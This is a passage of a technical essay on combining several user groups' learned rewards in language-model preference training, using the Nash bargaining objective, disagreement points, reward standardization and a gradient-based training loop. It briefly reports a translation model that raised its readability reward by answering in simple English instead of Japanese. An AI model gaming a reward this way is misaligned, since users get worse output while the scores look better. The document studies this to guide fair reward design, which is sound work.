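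*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that scale invariance means developers don't need to tune the relative sizes of the rewards. Its objective multiplies the users' rewards without first subtracting a disagreement point, so rescaling one user's rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant to them can.

### Why learned rewards have doubtful scales

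Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one response over the other. Those odds are higher when people care more or when they answer more consistently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less consistent annotators by dividing every reward difference by a temperature $T$.

Doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every reward difference. An annotator who picks the better response 90% of the time at $T = 1$ picks it 75% of the time at $T = 2$. A reward model fitted to the answers can recover only $r/T$, so a group of tired or hurried annotators ends up with smaller rewards than a group that cares just as much but took its time. If $T$ doubled for group 1, its gains from A, B and C would shrink to 4.5, 3 and 1.75. B would then have the largest sum instead of A, even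 though nobody's preferences had changed, while the Nash choice would stay the same.

The size of the rewards also depends on details of training. Most datasets contain a single judgment for each pair of responses, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that fitting such one-sided labels without restraint could push the reward differences toward infinity. The differences stay finite largely because the neural network is smooth, so it has to give similar responses similar scores. Two groups with equally strong preferences may therefore get rewards of different sizes if their reward models differ in architecture, regularization or training time.

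These distortions are harmless to the Nash objective if they multiply all of a group's rewards by the same number, but often they are not that uniform. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the annotator's attention vary from pair to pair. Log-odds of 2 for a pair could then come from a reward difference of 2 with full attention or a difference of 4 with half attention. The paper proves that comparison probabilities cannot separate reward from attention and from default leanings toward one response, so neither more data of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

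Disagreement within a group causes a similar problem. Suppose half the members prefer one response by a reward difference of 3, and the other half prefer the alternative by 1. The average difference is 1 in favor of the first response, but members choose it only 61% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model estimates a difference of 0.45. For a pair where all members prefer the same response by 1, the model would recover the full difference. Aouad and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed data, in which the fit gives more weight to people whose answers vary more, so those with the firmest views count least. No single factor $c_g$ can undo this, so developers who define groups should look for disagreement within them before trusting the group's reward.

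### The free constant for each prompt

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't say whether a good poem is better than a good piece of code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these comparisons leave a reward model with a separate free constant $k_g(x)$ for each prompt, which sets the zero of the reward scale for that prompt.

Measuring gains from the reference policy removes all of them at once:

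$$\begin{aligned} U'_g(\pi) - U'_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) &= \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_g(x,y)] + k_g(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g(x,y)] - k_g(x)\Big] \\ &= U_g(\pi) - U_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \end{aligned}$$

The constants cancel because both policies answer the same prompts. If the developer scored the reference policy on last year's prompts and the new policy on this year's, the constants would no longer cancel, and a change in what users ask could look like a gain or a loss.

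A scale that varies between prompts doesn't cancel. A group's rewards may be larger on code than on poetry, for example, if people judge code more consistently. An earlier example had two equally common prompts, with gains of (4, 0) or (1, 1) on the first and (0, 4) or (1, 1) on the second. Maximizing the Nash objective gives each group its favorite answer on the prompt it cares about most. Now suppose group 1's rewards come out six times too small on the first prompt only. Group 1 looks worse off than it is, and the policy that maximizes the objective compensates by giving group 2 its favorite answer on the second prompt only two thirds of the time. So the invariance protects against one unknown scale factor per group, and a developer still has to check that each reward model uses the same scale on every prompt.

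### What breaks the invariance

The proof covers multiplying a group's reward by a positive number and adding a constant, but many training pipelines change rewards in other ways before combining them.

Clipping is a common example. Suppose a developer caps every gain at 8 to keep extreme scores from disrupting training. With the original numbers, A gives (8, 1), B (6, 3) and C (3.5, 3.5), and B still has the largest product. After group 2's reward grows tenfold, all three responses give it more than 8, so the cap reduces each of those gains to 8. The responses then differ only in group 1's gains, and A wins because its gain for group 1 is the largest.

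Other nonlinear transformations have the same effect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends subtracting the reward of a reference response and then applying $\log \sigma(\cdot)$, so that improving an already good response counts for less. The subtraction removes the constant for each prompt, but the result still depends on the units, so diminishing returns make sense only after someone has decided how large an improvement one unit represents. If the developer applies this transformation to both groups' rewards, with a reference response at zero gain, the Nash choice is B with the original numbers and A after the tenfold increase.

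A fixed offset can break the invariance too. *TriAlign* (2026) trains a model on the product of $R_i + \epsilon$ over several social groups, where $R_i$ is a group's reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the reward grows by a factor of $c$ and $\epsilon$ stays the same, then

$$\log(cR_i + \epsilon) = \log c + \log\left(R_i + \frac{\epsilon}{c}\right)$$

Rescaling the reward is therefore equivalent to changing the offset $\epsilon$. This hardly matters when $\epsilon$ is tiny compared with the rewards, but it matters more for a group whose reward is close to zero.

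Zhong and colleagues add a much larger constant to each party's reward, which matters for every group. With 30 added to both groups' gains in the example, the product selects A with the original numbers and C after the tenfold increase, as the sum does. This happens because $\log(30 + u)$ is nearly a straight line when $u$ is small compared with 30, so maximizing the sum of these logarithms is almost the same as maximizing the sum of the gains.

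The KL penalty needs the most care, since nearly every method uses one. Writing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$ for the penalty averaged over prompts, a developer could subtract it from the logarithm of the product or from the product itself:

$$\sum_g \log\big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_g \big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$$

Only the first form preserves the invariance, because rescaling adds a constant to it and leaves the penalty unchanged. In the second form, rescaling multiplies the product by $c$ but not the penalty, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$.

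For example, suppose a cautious policy gives gains of (4, 2) with a KL divergence of 1, and a bolder one gives (6, 3) with a divergence of 6. With the raw product and $\beta = 3$, the cautious policy scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the bolder one scores 18 − 18 = 0. Multiplying group 2's reward by ten changes the scores to 77 and 162, so the bolder policy now scores higher. With logarithms and $\beta = 0.1$, the bolder policy leads by 0.31 both before and after the change. Logarithms also make $\beta$ easier to interpret. At 0.1, an extra unit of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the product of the gains by at least 10.5%.

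Subtracting the penalty from each group's reward, as in ordinary RLHF, and then taking logarithms also breaks the invariance, because rescaling a group's reward by $c$ multiplies its gain but not the penalty.

### Standardizing each reward and adding

A simpler way to deal with unequal units is to divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation and then add them. Researchers have developed this approach for models with several reward criteria, such as accuracy and length, but the arithmetic is the same for several groups of people.

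Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for that prompt. The "group" in the name is this set of responses. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and standardize the total. They prove that the reward with the largest variance then has the most influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the final score are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

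The difference showed when small models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model with three billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it answered in simple English instead of Japanese. A language model acting as judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was standardized separately, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

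In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardize each reward separately, but to solve a different problem. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, each of which can pass or fail two tests. If the first answer fails both, GRPO gives the second the same score whether it passes one test or two, because standardizing the total removes the difference. Standardizing each reward separately gives the second answer twice as high a score for passing both tests as for passing one. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, this method outperformed standardizing the total, and one small model's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest was up to 6.3% higher.

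Standardizing each reward separately protects against changes of unit just as the Nash objective does. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how their method ranks responses. Because the method standardizes within each prompt, it also removes differences in scale between prompts, which the Nash objective can't do.

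Standardizing each group's rewards separately on each prompt also removes real differences between prompts. In the example with two prompts, group 1 has 3 units at stake on the first prompt and group 2 has 1. After standardization, both groups have the same amount at stake but prefer opposite answers, so the two answers tie when the rewards are summed. The second prompt is a tie too. The method therefore doesn't favor giving each group its preferred answer on the prompt where it cares most, although doing so would raise each group's average gain from 1 to 2. A developer could use one standard deviation per group for all prompts, which would avoid the ties but lose the extra protection.

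Another weakness of standardizing is that the exchange rate between groups depends on which responses the model samples. If it samples A, B and C equally often, one unit for group 2 is worth about 2.1 units for group 1, and B has the largest sum. Adding a response D that gives group 1 nothing and takes five units from group 2 gives A the largest sum instead, even though neither group wants D. This happens because D spreads out group 2's rewards so much that one unit for group 2 is then worth slightly less than one for group 1. The rate also keeps changing during training, as the model learns to give some responses more often and others less. The Nash choice is B with or without D.

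Standardized rewards are also still added together, so the policy that maximizes their total can serve only the majority, as with any other sum. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a related criticism of *GDPO*, that its normalization implicitly weights the rewards and still lets conflicting preferences interfere with each other in training.

Neither remedy guarantees that training will make progress on every objective, because some are easier to learn than others. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared nine ways of combining them. One failed to learn anything. The other eight improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. These included Nash-MTL, which uses Nash's bargaining solution to combine the objectives'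 gradients. With a Qwen3 model of similar size and the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. Putting rewards in equal units is therefore not enough to prevent one objective from crowding out another, and the outcome also depends on the model.

### When the stakes really do differ

The main objection to scale invariance is that it ignores how much each group has at stake. Suppose group 2's numbers grew tenfold because a bad answer now harms its members ten times as much. There is then good reason to move from A to C, as the sum does, and staying at B seems to ignore a real change. If one group cares about the model's tone and another relies on it for medical information, it seems wrong to treat a 10% change in either group's gain as equally important.

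Scale invariance doesn't avoid comparing people's welfare, either. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) studies people with different preferences over lotteries for money and shows that several well-known rules are all utilitarian sums in different units. In Harsanyi's sum, the unit is a fixed shift of probability between prizes. In relative utilitarianism, which rescales utilities so that the gap between the best and worst prizes is the same for everyone, the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. In Nash welfare, the unit is a proportional change in how far a lottery is from certainty of the worst prize.

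Suppose the disagreement point is the reference policy. If the model goes back to that policy for a random half of its answers, every group loses half its gain. The Nash objective counts these losses as equal whether the gains were trivial or vital, and anyone who uses the objective accepts that comparison.

Preference comparisons rarely measure how much is at stake for each group. A tenfold difference between two groups' learned rewards could come from stronger feelings, more careful annotators, less disagreement within the group or a longer training run, so treating it as a difference in stakes would often be a mistake.

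Richer data can help, but only partly. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to pick the best of three responses, and recording how long they take to decide. Kaufmann and colleagues use decision times because quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. In simulations, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But people also differ in how fast they read and decide, so the method ranks decision times only within sets of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. Adding the groups' utilities requires comparing how much different people care, whereas this method can show only that a person cares more about one choice than another.

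When a developer has better evidence of what is at stake, such as records of the harm that wrong answers have caused, the objective can take it into account through explicit weights. Multiplying each group's logarithm by a weight $w_g$ keeps the invariance, so the weights have the same effect whatever units the reward models use. If group 2's weight is five times group 1's, a 1% loss to group 2 cancels a 5% gain to group 1, and the Nash choice in the example moves from B to C. If group 2's weight is less than a sixth of group 1's, the choice moves to A. Someone has to choose and defend these weights, whereas a plain sum of learned rewards also weights the groups but does so without anyone choosing the weights.

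Weights may not work as intended in training. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the easier reward only after the model had met a threshold on the harder one. They tested criteria such as accuracy and length, and they summed standardized rewards, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to weighted logarithms of group gains.

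The Nash objective does respond to differences in stakes between prompts within a group, because it is invariant only to a factor that multiplies all of the group's rewards. A developer who knows that group 2 has more at stake on medical questions than on others can multiply its rewards on those prompts alone. The trained model should then favor group 2's preferences more often on medical questions and other groups' preferences more often elsewhere.

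## Where should the disagreement point be set?

Rescaling a group's reward doesn't change which model maximizes the Nash objective, but moving the group's disagreement point, the reward level from which its gains are measured, can. User groups don't hold negotiations that could fail, so a developer can't use bargaining theory to determine where that point should be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face the same problem when they treat the moral theories a person finds plausible as parties to a bargain. They see no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement, so they take the task to be choosing a disagreement point that leads to acceptable results. For a developer, the most likely alternative to an agreement is a model trained on preference comparisons pooled across groups, which is hardly neutral.

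### How the zero sets the exchange rate

If group $g$'s utility rises slightly, the logarithm of its gain rises by that amount divided by the gain:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial U_g}\log(U_g - d_g) = \frac{1}{U_g - d_g}$$

The Nash objective gives more weight to a unit of utility when it goes to a group with a small gain over its disagreement point $d_g$. Raising $d_g$ shrinks that gain, so a better fallback gives a group more influence over the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about bargaining, where a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position.

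The responses A, B and C from earlier have gains of (9, 1), (6, 3) and (3.5, 3.5) over the reference policy. At B, the Nash objective gives a unit of gain for group 2 twice the weight of a unit for group 1, and A overtakes B only if that ratio falls below 1.5. If each group's disagreement utility is set 20 units lower, the gains at B become 26 and 23, the ratio falls to 1.13, and A overtakes B.

| Response | Product, zeros at the reference policy | Product, both zeros 20 lower |
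|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 609 |
| B | 18 | 598 |
| C | 12.25 | 552.25 |

The Nash choice is now A, the same as the utilitarian one. To see why, let $v_g$ be group $g$'s original gain and $z$ the distance by which both zeros drop. When $z$ is much larger than the gains,

$$\sum_g \log(z + v_g) = G\log z + \frac{1}{z}\Big(\sum_g v_g - \frac{1}{2z}\sum_g v_g^2 + \cdots\Big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. Inside the brackets, the sum of the gains doesn't depend on $z$, while the later terms shrink as $z$ grows, so the ranking approaches the utilitarian one. Among policies with the same total, the squared term still favors the one that divides the gains most evenly.

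If the model can randomize, the shift is gradual. B remains the best policy until $z$ reaches 3. Between 3 and 15, the best policy gives A with probability $(z-3)/12$ and B otherwise. From $z = 15$, it always gives A.

Other disagreement points lead to other choices. In the next table, all utilities are still counted from the original reference policy.

| Disagreement point | Its entries | Nash choice | Resulting utilities |
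|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference policy | (0, 0) | B | (6, 3) |
| Lowest utility each group gets from A, B or C | (3.5, 1) | 8% A, 92% B | (6.25, 2.83) |
| A reference policy that already favors group 1 | (3, 0) | 25% A, 75% B | (6.75, 2.5) |
| Random choice between the groups' favorites | (6.25, 2.25) | 23% A, 77% B | (6.69, 2.54) |
| A deployed model that always answers A | (9, 1) | None, since no policy helps both groups | (9, 1) if A stays |

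Some decisions are less sensitive to the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two extreme options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a compromise worth (0.7, 0.7). With equal weights, the compromise wins whether the disagreement point is the worst case, a point 20 units lower or a random choice between the extremes, because it has the largest sum as well as the largest product. A developer can check how sensitive a decision is by recomputing the result under a few disagreement points.

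### Fixed zeros and worst cases

The simplest option is to put every group's rewards on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, and multiply them as they are. This assumes that a score of 0 means the same thing for every group. It also favors groups with low scores. Suppose answers score between 0.8 and 0.9 for one group and between 0.1 and 0.2 for another. Moving from the bottom to the top of the range is a 12.5% gain for the first group and a 100% gain for the second. The second group may be badly served, or its reward model may just have shifted all its scores down, a possibility that preference comparisons can't rule out.

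Zhong and colleagues fix the zero with $C_0$, the constant that they add to every party's reward. Suppose that rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$ before the addition. $C_0$ has to be larger than $M$ to keep every value positive, and the exchange rate between two parties can then never exceed

$$\frac{C_0 + M}{C_0 - M}$$

This limit is 21 when $C_0 = 1.1M$, 3 when $C_0 = 2M$, and 1.22 when $C_0 = 10M$. In the example, B needs a rate of at least 1.5 to win, so it can't win once $C_0$ exceeds $5M$. Even the smallest permitted constant may be large in practice, because $M$ is a worst-case bound and realistic policies probably use only a small part of the range.

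Zhong and colleagues' guarantees hold only for the constant they fix in advance. In their two-party example, all three responses have the same sum, so the compromise has the largest product by exactly 1/4 whatever the constant. The example therefore doesn't show how much the constant can matter.

Another candidate is the lowest utility that each group could get from any available response. For a language model this is very low, since the model could produce insults, dangerous advice or gibberish. The gap between this utility and that of an ordinary answer is likely to be much larger than the differences among good answers, which again makes maximizing the product more like maximizing the sum.

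The worst case also differs between groups, and the groups that could be harmed most lose influence. If hateful text about a group is among the possible responses, that group's zero is very low. Any decent policy then gives it a large gain over that zero, so further improvements for it add little to the Nash objective. In the example, lowering only group 2's zero by 5 is enough to make A the Nash choice.

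Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between two moral views, one that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The first view values three applications at 10, 20 and 15, and the second values them at 10, 0 and 9. If the views have equal weight and each view's disagreement point is its lowest value, the third application wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Then a fourth application arrives, proposing painful experiments on rats, and the two views value it at −50 and 0. The first view's disagreement point drops from 10 to −50, and the first application now beats the third by 600 to 585. An application that neither view supports has therefore moved the choice toward the humans-only view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to look for the lowest values only among Pareto efficient options. That is easy with four applications, but for a language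 model it would require training many policies to find the efficient outcomes.

### The reference policy and the deployed model

Using the reference policy assumes that the model before preference training is an acceptable fallback. The developer already has this model, and measuring gains from it removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. It also gives the objective a clear meaning: every group should be better off with preference training than without it.

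The drawback is that groups the reference policy already serves well keep an advantage. Suppose the reference policy learned mostly from text by people like group 1, and so gives group 1 three units more than in the original example. The Nash choice then gives group 1 an expected utility of 6.75 instead of 6, and group 2 2.5 instead of 3. As long as the best policy is a mixture of A and B, each further unit of initial advantage raises group 1's expected utility after training by half a unit and lowers group 2's by a third of a unit. The KL penalty adds to the bias because it penalizes policies for moving away from the same reference. Changing the disagreement point alone would therefore not remove the whole advantage.

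The disagreement point can instead be the currently deployed model, because people rely on how it behaves now and will experience any decline as a loss, even if the new version is still better than the untrained model. But the deployed model has usually been through earlier preference training, so measuring from it preserves whatever compromise that training made. If pooled training served the majority best, the majority starts each new round from a stronger position.

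Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, discuss the same question for prediction models that serve several groups. They allow a deployed model as the baseline if it clearly represents the situation before the intervention. They consider a baseline generally unsuitable if it already embodies a compromise, partly because a group that is happy with the compromise has no reason to bargain. The last row of the table of disagreement points is an extreme case, in which the deployed model always answers A. Group 1 can then only lose from a change, and group 2 can't gain anything without group 1's consent.

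Methods that bargain over each training step set the disagreement point to no parameter update, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains. The fallback is therefore the current model, which changes with each step and includes whatever each group has gained so far. As a result, the final model is not necessarily the one with the largest product of gains over the original reference policy.

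The reference policy is the easiest of these baselines to defend for a first round of preference training, because nobody has yet tuned it to some groups' preferences at the expense of others'. It may still favor some groups, so a developer should check whose preferences it already satisfies.

### A random choice among the groups' favorites

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider the "random dictator," a lottery that gives each party's favorite option a probability equal to that party's weight. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) uses a two-party version in which a fair draw decides who chooses the outcome if the parties can't agree. For a language model, the developer would train one policy for each group and pick among them at random.

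This fallback assumes that every group has a claim to decide, either equally or in proportion to its size. It favors groups that do fairly well under other groups' favorites. In the example, group 1 gets 9 from its own favorite and 3.5 from group 2's, for an average of 6.25. B gives group 1 less than that, so B alone is no longer acceptable to group 1, and the Nash choice mixes in some A.

Using the random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point can leave very little to bargain over. If only two responses are possible and two groups disagree about which is better, any change to the lottery helps one group and hurts the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the disagreement point is the worst case instead, the Nash choice between two such options is still the random-dictator lottery.

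Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is a simulation for donors who are uncertain about ethics. Moral worldviews act as delegates who divide a budget among charitable projects, and Nash bargaining is one of the rules users can select. People who worked on the tool found that the results were very sensitive to the disagreement point. They first set it at the outcome where each worldview spends its own share of the budget. Most worldviews had a project that suited them well, so few compromises were better for everyone. Setting the disagreement point at a neutral zero did produce compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred to keep their own share.

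In the tool's published example, delegates loosely modeled on a survey of effective altruists divide a budget among nine projects. Nash bargaining gave much the same split as letting each worldview spend its own share. Groups of users may have more room for agreement than these moral theories splitting a budget. For example, if one group wants positive movie reviews and another wants concise ones, a review that is both serves them better than giving each its favorite style half the time. The more a prompt allows such combinations, the more the groups can gain over a random choice among their favorites.

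Game theory also provides ways to derive a disagreement point instead of choosing one. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) proposes a two-phase training method for networks with several objectives. The first phase treats the objectives as players in a competitive game and finds a Nash equilibrium. The losses at that equilibrium become the disagreement levels for the second phase, which is cooperative.

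*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a "threat game" that Nash proposed in 1953. Each party chooses what it will do if the talks fail, then receives the bargaining solution computed from those choices. A party may gain by threatening an action that would hurt itself but hurt the other party more. The game suits rivals who can act on their own, but groups of users take no such actions when a developer cancels a training run. If the developer asked the groups to name their own fallbacks, each would also have a reason to overstate how good its fallback is.

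### When there is little or nothing to gain

Sometimes no policy improves on the disagreement point for every group. A developer can test for this by first maximizing the smallest gain across groups and checking whether it is above zero. Gains are averaged over all prompts, so a group can lose on one topic and still gain overall. Conflict on a few topics therefore doesn't by itself cause the problem. The problem is probably more common when the baseline is a deployed model, since earlier training will have already made many of the improvements that everyone wants.

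Keeping the baseline in such a case gives every group a veto. Lowering the zeros lets training continue but can leave some groups worse off. Suppose the only alternative to the reference policy gives group 1 five units and takes one from group 2. If both zeros are lowered by 2 units, the Nash solution uses the alternative 80% of the time, and group 2 loses 0.8 units on average. Han and colleagues call this kind of bargaining problem degenerate. They mention a technical way to keep a solution defined, but object that it would violate the principle that cooperation should not harm participants. A developer who lowers the zeros to get past a veto should therefore say how large a loss each group may have to accept.

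A group that can gain only a tiny amount causes a different problem. Suppose one policy gives gains of (10, 0), another gives (0, 0.1), and the model can randomize between them. The Nash choice uses each policy half the time, for gains of (5, 0.05). Group 1 gives up 5 units so that group 2 can gain 0.05. At these gains, the training weight is 1/0.05 = 20 on group 2's utility and 1/5 = 0.2 on group 1's, so group 2's preferences can dominate the gradient.

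This is reasonable if group 2's reward model just happens to use small units. It is much harder to defend if group 2 already has nearly everything it wants, and the comparisons may look the same in both cases. The result is also sensitive to measurement error. Overestimating what the reference policy gives group 2 by only 0.05 would make its gain disappear. (All gains are zero at the start of training from the reference policy, which causes numerical trouble of its own.)

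One remedy is to cap the weights. The Nash-MTL method that Lu and Jiang tested gives each objective a weight close to 1 divided by its improvement at the current step, and they set a maximum weight to keep the calculation stable. But rescaling a reward changes which weights reach the maximum, so with a cap, the result again depends partly on the units. Another remedy is to take the nearly satisfied group out of the product and require only that it not end up worse off. In the example, the best policy would then give (10, 0). Someone still has to decide how small a group's possible gain must be before it is removed from the product.

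### Measuring each gain against the best a group could get

Han and colleagues propose comparing a group's gain with the most it could have gained. In the notation for language models, with $U_g^*$ as the highest utility that any policy gives group $g$, their measure is

$$\rho_g(\pi) = \frac{U_g(\pi) - d_g}{U_g^* - d_g}$$

They choose the model that maximizes the smallest of these fractions. With two groups, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 21% of the time and B 79% in the example. If the baseline is one of the available models, no group ends up below it, because the baseline scores zero for everyone.

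An experiment with 2018 US census data tested the idea on income prediction. It divided full-time workers in each of the 50 states by sex or by race and predicted their income from one of four features (age, education, marital status or householder status), giving 400 cases. The baseline predicted the average income for everyone. For each case, the experiment fitted linear models with 10,001 different weightings of the two groups to trace the possible trade-offs, then compared the models that different fairness rules select.

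The two groups often had very different amounts to gain. One group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of the cases, and the two were roughly equal in only 27%. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's own best result, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers below the baseline by 74% of theirs. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57%. With education as the predictor and workers divided by sex, minimax regret gave women in the state 58% of their possible improvement and put men 28% below the baseline.

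These results are a good argument against comparing raw units but not against the Nash objective, which is also scale invariant and doesn't leave a group below the baseline. Han and colleagues' case against Nash is Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity argument, that a more capable model can leave a group worse off. That argument is weaker with more than two groups, because no rule can then combine full monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. For such cases, Han and colleagues raise the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, which satisfies only a modified form of monotonicity.

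The method still requires a choice of baseline, and Han and colleagues say that changing the baseline defines a different bargaining problem. When both baselines in the example drop by 20, the share of A rises from 21% to 44%, whereas under the Nash objective it rises from 0% to 100%. If the baselines keep falling, the method's share of A approaches 50%, where each group is 1.5 units short of its best result. Minimax regret aims for equal shortfalls, so with a very low baseline the method turns into that rule, which did so badly in North Dakota.

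Tiny possible gains also cause problems here because they appear in the denominator. Under Han and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data, halving the smallest possible gain roughly quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. They acknowledge that such guarantees break down for overparameterized models, and large neural networks are usually overparameterized. Applying the method to a language model would require an extra training run for each group to estimate $U_g^*$.

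## How is a model trained on the Nash objective?

Ordinary RLHF trains a policy to earn a single reward. Training on the Nash objective can use nearly all of the same method, because at each point in training the objective acts like a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The weights depend on how much each group has gained so far, so the developer has to re-estimate them as the policy changes.

### The gradient

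Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log objective is a weighted sum of the groups' own gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_g \log\big(U_g(\pi_\theta) - d_g\big) = \sum_g \lambda_g \nabla_\theta U_g(\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{1}{U_g(\pi_\theta) - d_g}$$

As before, a group with a smaller gain gets a larger weight. If groups count in proportion to their population, the group's population share replaces the 1 in the numerator.

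To raise one group's utility, the standard policy-gradient method increases the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla_\theta U_g(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(\sum_g \lambda_g r_g(x,y)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same construction for any smooth concave function of several average rewards. The groups' rewards are combined into one score before any gradient is computed, so each training step needs only one backward pass through the language model, however many groups there are. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of any group's reward, since multiplying $r_g$ by ten divides $\lambda_g$ by ten.

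### The best policy under a KL penalty

Now subtract the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$ from the sum of logarithms. A logarithm never rises above its tangent line, so for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ under which every group gains,

$$\log\big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big) \le \log\big(U_g(\pi^*) - d_g\big) + \lambda_g^*\big(U_g(\pi) - U_g(\pi^*)\big)$$

where $\lambda_g^*$ is one over group $g$'s gain under $\pi^*$. Suppose $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the fixed reward $\sum_g \lambda_g^* r_g$ with the same penalty. Adding up the inequality over the groups then shows that no other policy does better than $\pi^*$ on the Nash objective either. With fixed weights the problem is ordinary RLHF, whose solution is the reference policy tilted by the exponential of the reward:

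$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g \lambda_g^* r_g(x,y)\Big), \qquad \lambda_g^* = \frac{1}{U_g(\pi^*) - d_g}$$

These two equations don't yet give a way to compute the policy, because the policy and the weights depend on each other. But the objective is strictly concave in the response probabilities, so only one policy satisfies both equations.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives response X 20% of the time, Y 5% of the time, and a third response that neither group values the rest of the time. X is worth 1 to group 1 and Y is worth 1 to group 2. With $\beta = 1$ and gains measured from the reference policy, the solution gives X 55% of the time and Y 32%. The gains are 0.354 and 0.273, so the weights are 2.82 and 3.67. Y's odds against the third response rise by a factor of $e^{3.67}$, or about 39, which matches the formula.

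### The training loop

A developer can look for this policy by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, let the current policy answer each one several times, and score every answer with every group's reward model.
2. For each group, average the scores and subtract the reference policy's average score on the same prompts. The result is the group's estimated gain.
3. Set each weight to one over the estimated gain, preferably after averaging the estimate over recent batches.
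4. Give each answer the single score $\sum_g \lambda_g r_g(x,y)$ and take an ordinary RLHF step with the KL penalty.

The policy should move only a little between weight updates. Suppose a developer instead trained to the optimum after each update, without a penalty, in the example with gains of (9, 1) from A, (6, 3) from B and (3.5, 3.5) from C. Equal weights lead to A. The gains at A then set the weights to 1/9 and 1, which favor C, with a score of 3.89 against 3.67 for B. The gains at C are equal, so the weights become equal again and training returns to A. It keeps alternating between A and C and never reaches B, which has the largest product. Averaging the policies breaks the cycle, because an even mixture of A and C has gains of 6.25 and 2.25, and the resulting weights favor B.

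Some RLHF algorithms, such as GRPO, standardize scores separately on each prompt. Doing this to the combined score in step 4 changes how much each prompt counts, so the trained policy no longer maximizes the product of the groups' average gains.

Even a careful version of the training loop can stall, because the objective is concave in the response probabilities but not in the network's parameters. There is guaranteed to be one best policy, but training may not find it.

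### Three objectives that look alike

"The product of the groups' gains" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies what to average before multiplying. Group $g$'s gain from response $y$ to prompt $x$, written $\delta_g(x,y)$, is the group's reward for that response minus the reference policy's average reward on the same prompt. A developer could average each group's gains over all prompts and responses before multiplying, average only over the responses to each prompt, or multiply the gains separately for every response.

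The earlier example with two equally common prompts shows how the three differ. On the first prompt, the choice is between gains of (4, 0) and (1, 1), and on the second between (0, 4) and (1, 1).

| Level of the product | Log objective | Share of (4, 0) on the first prompt | Each group's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | $\sum_g \log \mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[\delta_g]$ | 100% | 2 |
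| Each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_x \sum_g \log \mathbb{E}_y[\delta_g]$ | 33% | 1.33 |
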